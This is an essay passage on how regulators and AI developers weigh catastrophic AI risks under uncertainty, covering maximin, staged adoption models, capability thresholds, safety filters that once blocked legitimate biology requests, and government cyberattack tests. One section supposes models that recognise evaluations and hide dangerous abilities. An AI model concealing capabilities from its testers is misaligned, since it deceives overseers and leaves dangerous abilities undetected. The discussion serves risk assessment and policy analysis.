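The second rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second gamble looks wiser. A Lawfare article applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that regulation which reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until people can quantify the costs and benefits.

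The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more doubtful. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.
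- The risk has a fat tail, in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, expected value may already favour the precaution, so maximin adds little. It adds the most under the fourth. Sunstein warns that even under the third and fourth conditions, the choice is still hard when removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He calls such possible gains "miracles", the mirror image of the worst cases. AI might bring some, such as cures for major diseases.

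Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it ignores possible benefits. It favours an option that could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 over one that could turn out anywhere from −6 to 1,000. John Rawls, who made the rule famous in his theory of justice, thought it suited people who care little about gaining more than the minimum they can be sure of, but few people care so little about a benefit such as a cure for cancer.

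Precaution has its own risks. A ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without a vaccine that only AI could have designed in time to stop an engineered pandemic. If the worst outcome is extinction with or without a ban, maximin ranks the two options equally. Only the probabilities of the two disasters could break the tie, but maximin is meant to work without probabilities.

A rule that requires precautions whenever a danger is merely possible also has no stopping point. Nobody can prove that a complex AI system lacks every dangerous ability, and each new safeguard leaves some other danger uncovered. Gardiner proposes applying maximin only to realistic threats. That is sensible, but deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough idea of how probable they are.

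Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the same problem in politics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary regulation. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run a copy. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict these "open-weight" models, and might then require approval for every new release. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

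Their cautionary example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. This shows that precaution can threaten something valuable, though it's easy to pick such an example in hindsight. The rollback also suggests that escalation isn't inevitable.

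### Waiting and learning

"Wait and see" can mean delaying the use of a technology until people know more about its dangers, or using it and delaying precautions.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model the first kind of waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage wherever people use it. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster is coming, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

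In their numerical example, the chance that the disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should switch when:

Extra output this year > chance that disaster strikes this year × chance of being stuck × total later loss if stuck

At the start, the chance of a disaster within the year is about 1%, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it. A sector that uses the technology therefore has about a 0.5% chance of getting stuck that year, so it should switch to it only if its loss from being stuck would be less than 200 times the extra output it gains that year. After 20 years without a disaster, that limit rises to about 475 times. The sectors that would lose least switch first, and the others follow at an increasing rate.

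A more capable technology should spread more slowly if it might cause a disaster. In one comparison, the chance of disaster starts at 20% and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, everyone should have switched to it after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, the switch should take almost 60 years, and the extra delay comes entirely from its greater capability. A more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, so sectors that are stuck with it lose more. Starting a few years late also gives up only a small part of the future gains when those gains are very large.

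Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right numbers. The disasters they consider include some that people would survive, such as mass unemployment and disinformation that harms democracy. Their model is also about how quickly people adopt a technology, and slow adoption by banks and hospitals would not prevent a system from escaping human control while its developers are still testing it.

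Another economist, Joshua Gans, argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that some harms appear only when people use a technology. For example, a laboratory test may not show how chatbots affect students' motivation over several years. Gans therefore objects to the assumption that dangers become known with time, regardless of how many people use the technology.

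Here is a simplified version of his argument, with invented numbers. People can use AI for two periods. It brings a benefit of 1 in each, and also does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Let *p* be the chance that it is harmful. If people can't learn anything, using it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 25%. But suppose the first period reveals the truth and people can then stop. The expected result of trying it is:

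(1 − 4*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 1

The first part is the result of the trial period, and the second is the benefit of continuing, which people do only if AI proves harmless. At *p* = 30%, the total is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good should try it. If they could not stop, they would expect to lose 0.2 in each period and should not try it.

Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with the best rate if nobody could learn anything. In the table, an optimist is someone who initially expects AI to do more good than harm.

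| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

His objection is strongest for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs and misinformation, because people can notice and correct them. It is very weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. It could still apply to catastrophic risks if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first and widespread use reveals the problem while people can still stop.

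The second kind of waiting, postponing precautions, requires a forecast of how much time is left. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) supported continued research on alignment but advised policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent harms. It argued that AI progress had slowed and that there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. Fifteen months later, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. This undermines the claim of a slowdown, which the advice relied on, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

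### Measures that help in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they doubt that evidence will settle their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. Compromise is difficult because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same systems. In the 2000s, computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it.

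The fourth rule is therefore to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Its "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. In biosecurity, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders more carefully, which makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker has used AI.

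A measure that helps a little in every future can be worth less than one that helps enormously in a single future. Suppose the first brings a benefit of 1 whatever happens, and the second brings 50 if AI becomes superintelligent and nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance of superintelligence, the second has an expected benefit of 5. The first has the higher expected benefit only if that chance is below 2%, so choosing measures that help in every future still depends partly on the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

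Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend some measures that don't meet the "no regret" standard, such as supporting open-weight models. These models spread power and give defenders access to good tools, but the two accept that open weights might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as the two expect. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies here.

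Resilience also needs money and cooperation from many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little, and suspect that drastic controls are tempting partly because a president can impose them without Congress. They estimate that restricting access to the best models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Those months could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to repair their systems.

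Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate before they decide what to regulate. They argue that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on this because it starts from uncertainty about the risks in question. Their proposals include reporting requirements for AI companies, government testing of new models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. This capacity takes years to build. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be negligible, which seems optimistic if the testing becomes compulsory. Governments would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough to use their new powers.

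Other dangerous industries combine several of these rules. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five use firm guarantees against unacceptable events and probability estimates for other risks. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees because they don't understand in enough detail how their models work.

### Safeguards before proof

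The safety policy Anthropic had in force in 2025 covered cases where a dangerous capability could not be ruled out. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold, and also when the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The company's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes their two main parts. Separate AI systems screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a very large file unnoticed.

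The company wanted to practise using these safeguards before they became essential. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most such commitments are still voluntary.

Expected value can justify this decision without a precise probability, because safeguards whose burden is far smaller than the harm they might prevent are worth having even if an attack is unlikely. A strict maximin rule would probably have kept the model off the market, because safeguards can fail. Anthropic also limited its precautions. It ruled out the need for the next level of protection and was willing to remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

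The safeguards required extra computing and blocked some requests from legitimate users. Biology is especially difficult because useful and dangerous work can look alike. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards*, 2026). In August 2026, an update to a later model, Claude Fable 5, made its biology safeguards intervene about 85% less often. If the new version still stops the dangerous requests, most of the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

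### Judging a model to be below the line

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. The lower one covered models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one covered models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind.

Anthropic judged several models in a row to be above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but not with great confidence. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, it called this judgement "much less clear" than the ones on earlier models. It held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and kept the existing biological safeguards on the version for general use. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Anthropic gives only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Mythos, and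 sells the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, as Fable. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is that people could misuse the model's abilities for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened. If models improve gradually, a company can see one approaching the threshold and prepare for its successor. If the next model improves suddenly, the company may get no warning until it has built the model and is eager to release it. The tests can also be slow to repeat. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes how much that judgement depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

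A clean result is also less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test would reveal that ability nine times out of ten. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If the model recognises half of the tests and hides the ability in those cases, the test reveals it 45% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 12%. A company that treats anything below 5% as ruled out could rule out the ability in the first case but not in the second. Choosing a threshold like this in advance would limit a "cannot rule it out" policy, which could otherwise apply to any ability that is merely possible.

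Companies can take different precautions for different models below the same threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* notes that Anthropic already protects against risks beyond the lower threshold before a model has clearly reached the higher one. It proposes warning levels between the two, based on how far a model removes the obstacles that now hold back weapon-makers. Companies could then strengthen their precautions as the evidence grows, though someone would still have to decide where each level begins.

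### A limit that fell within months

Recent computer security tests show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. In April 2026, an AI model for the first time beat a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded against the institute's much harder test, a simulated company network with strong protection. But in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that both newer OpenAI models had compromised the harder network in every run they completed, without human help.

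The models had advantages that real attackers might not have. Their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for relying on resilience partly because society has already absorbed tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. The result weakens that argument, because those tools leave someone else to exploit or repair the flaws, while the two models compromised a whole network by themselves.

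The report on the hard network came less than eight months after the first success on the easy one. Anyone who waited for the harder test to show a danger before improving real defences would have had very little time. If a hospital system needs three years to replace its old software, it has to start while the best available models are still failing such tests. It may spend money on a threat that never arrives, but better software would also protect its patients' records from human hackers.
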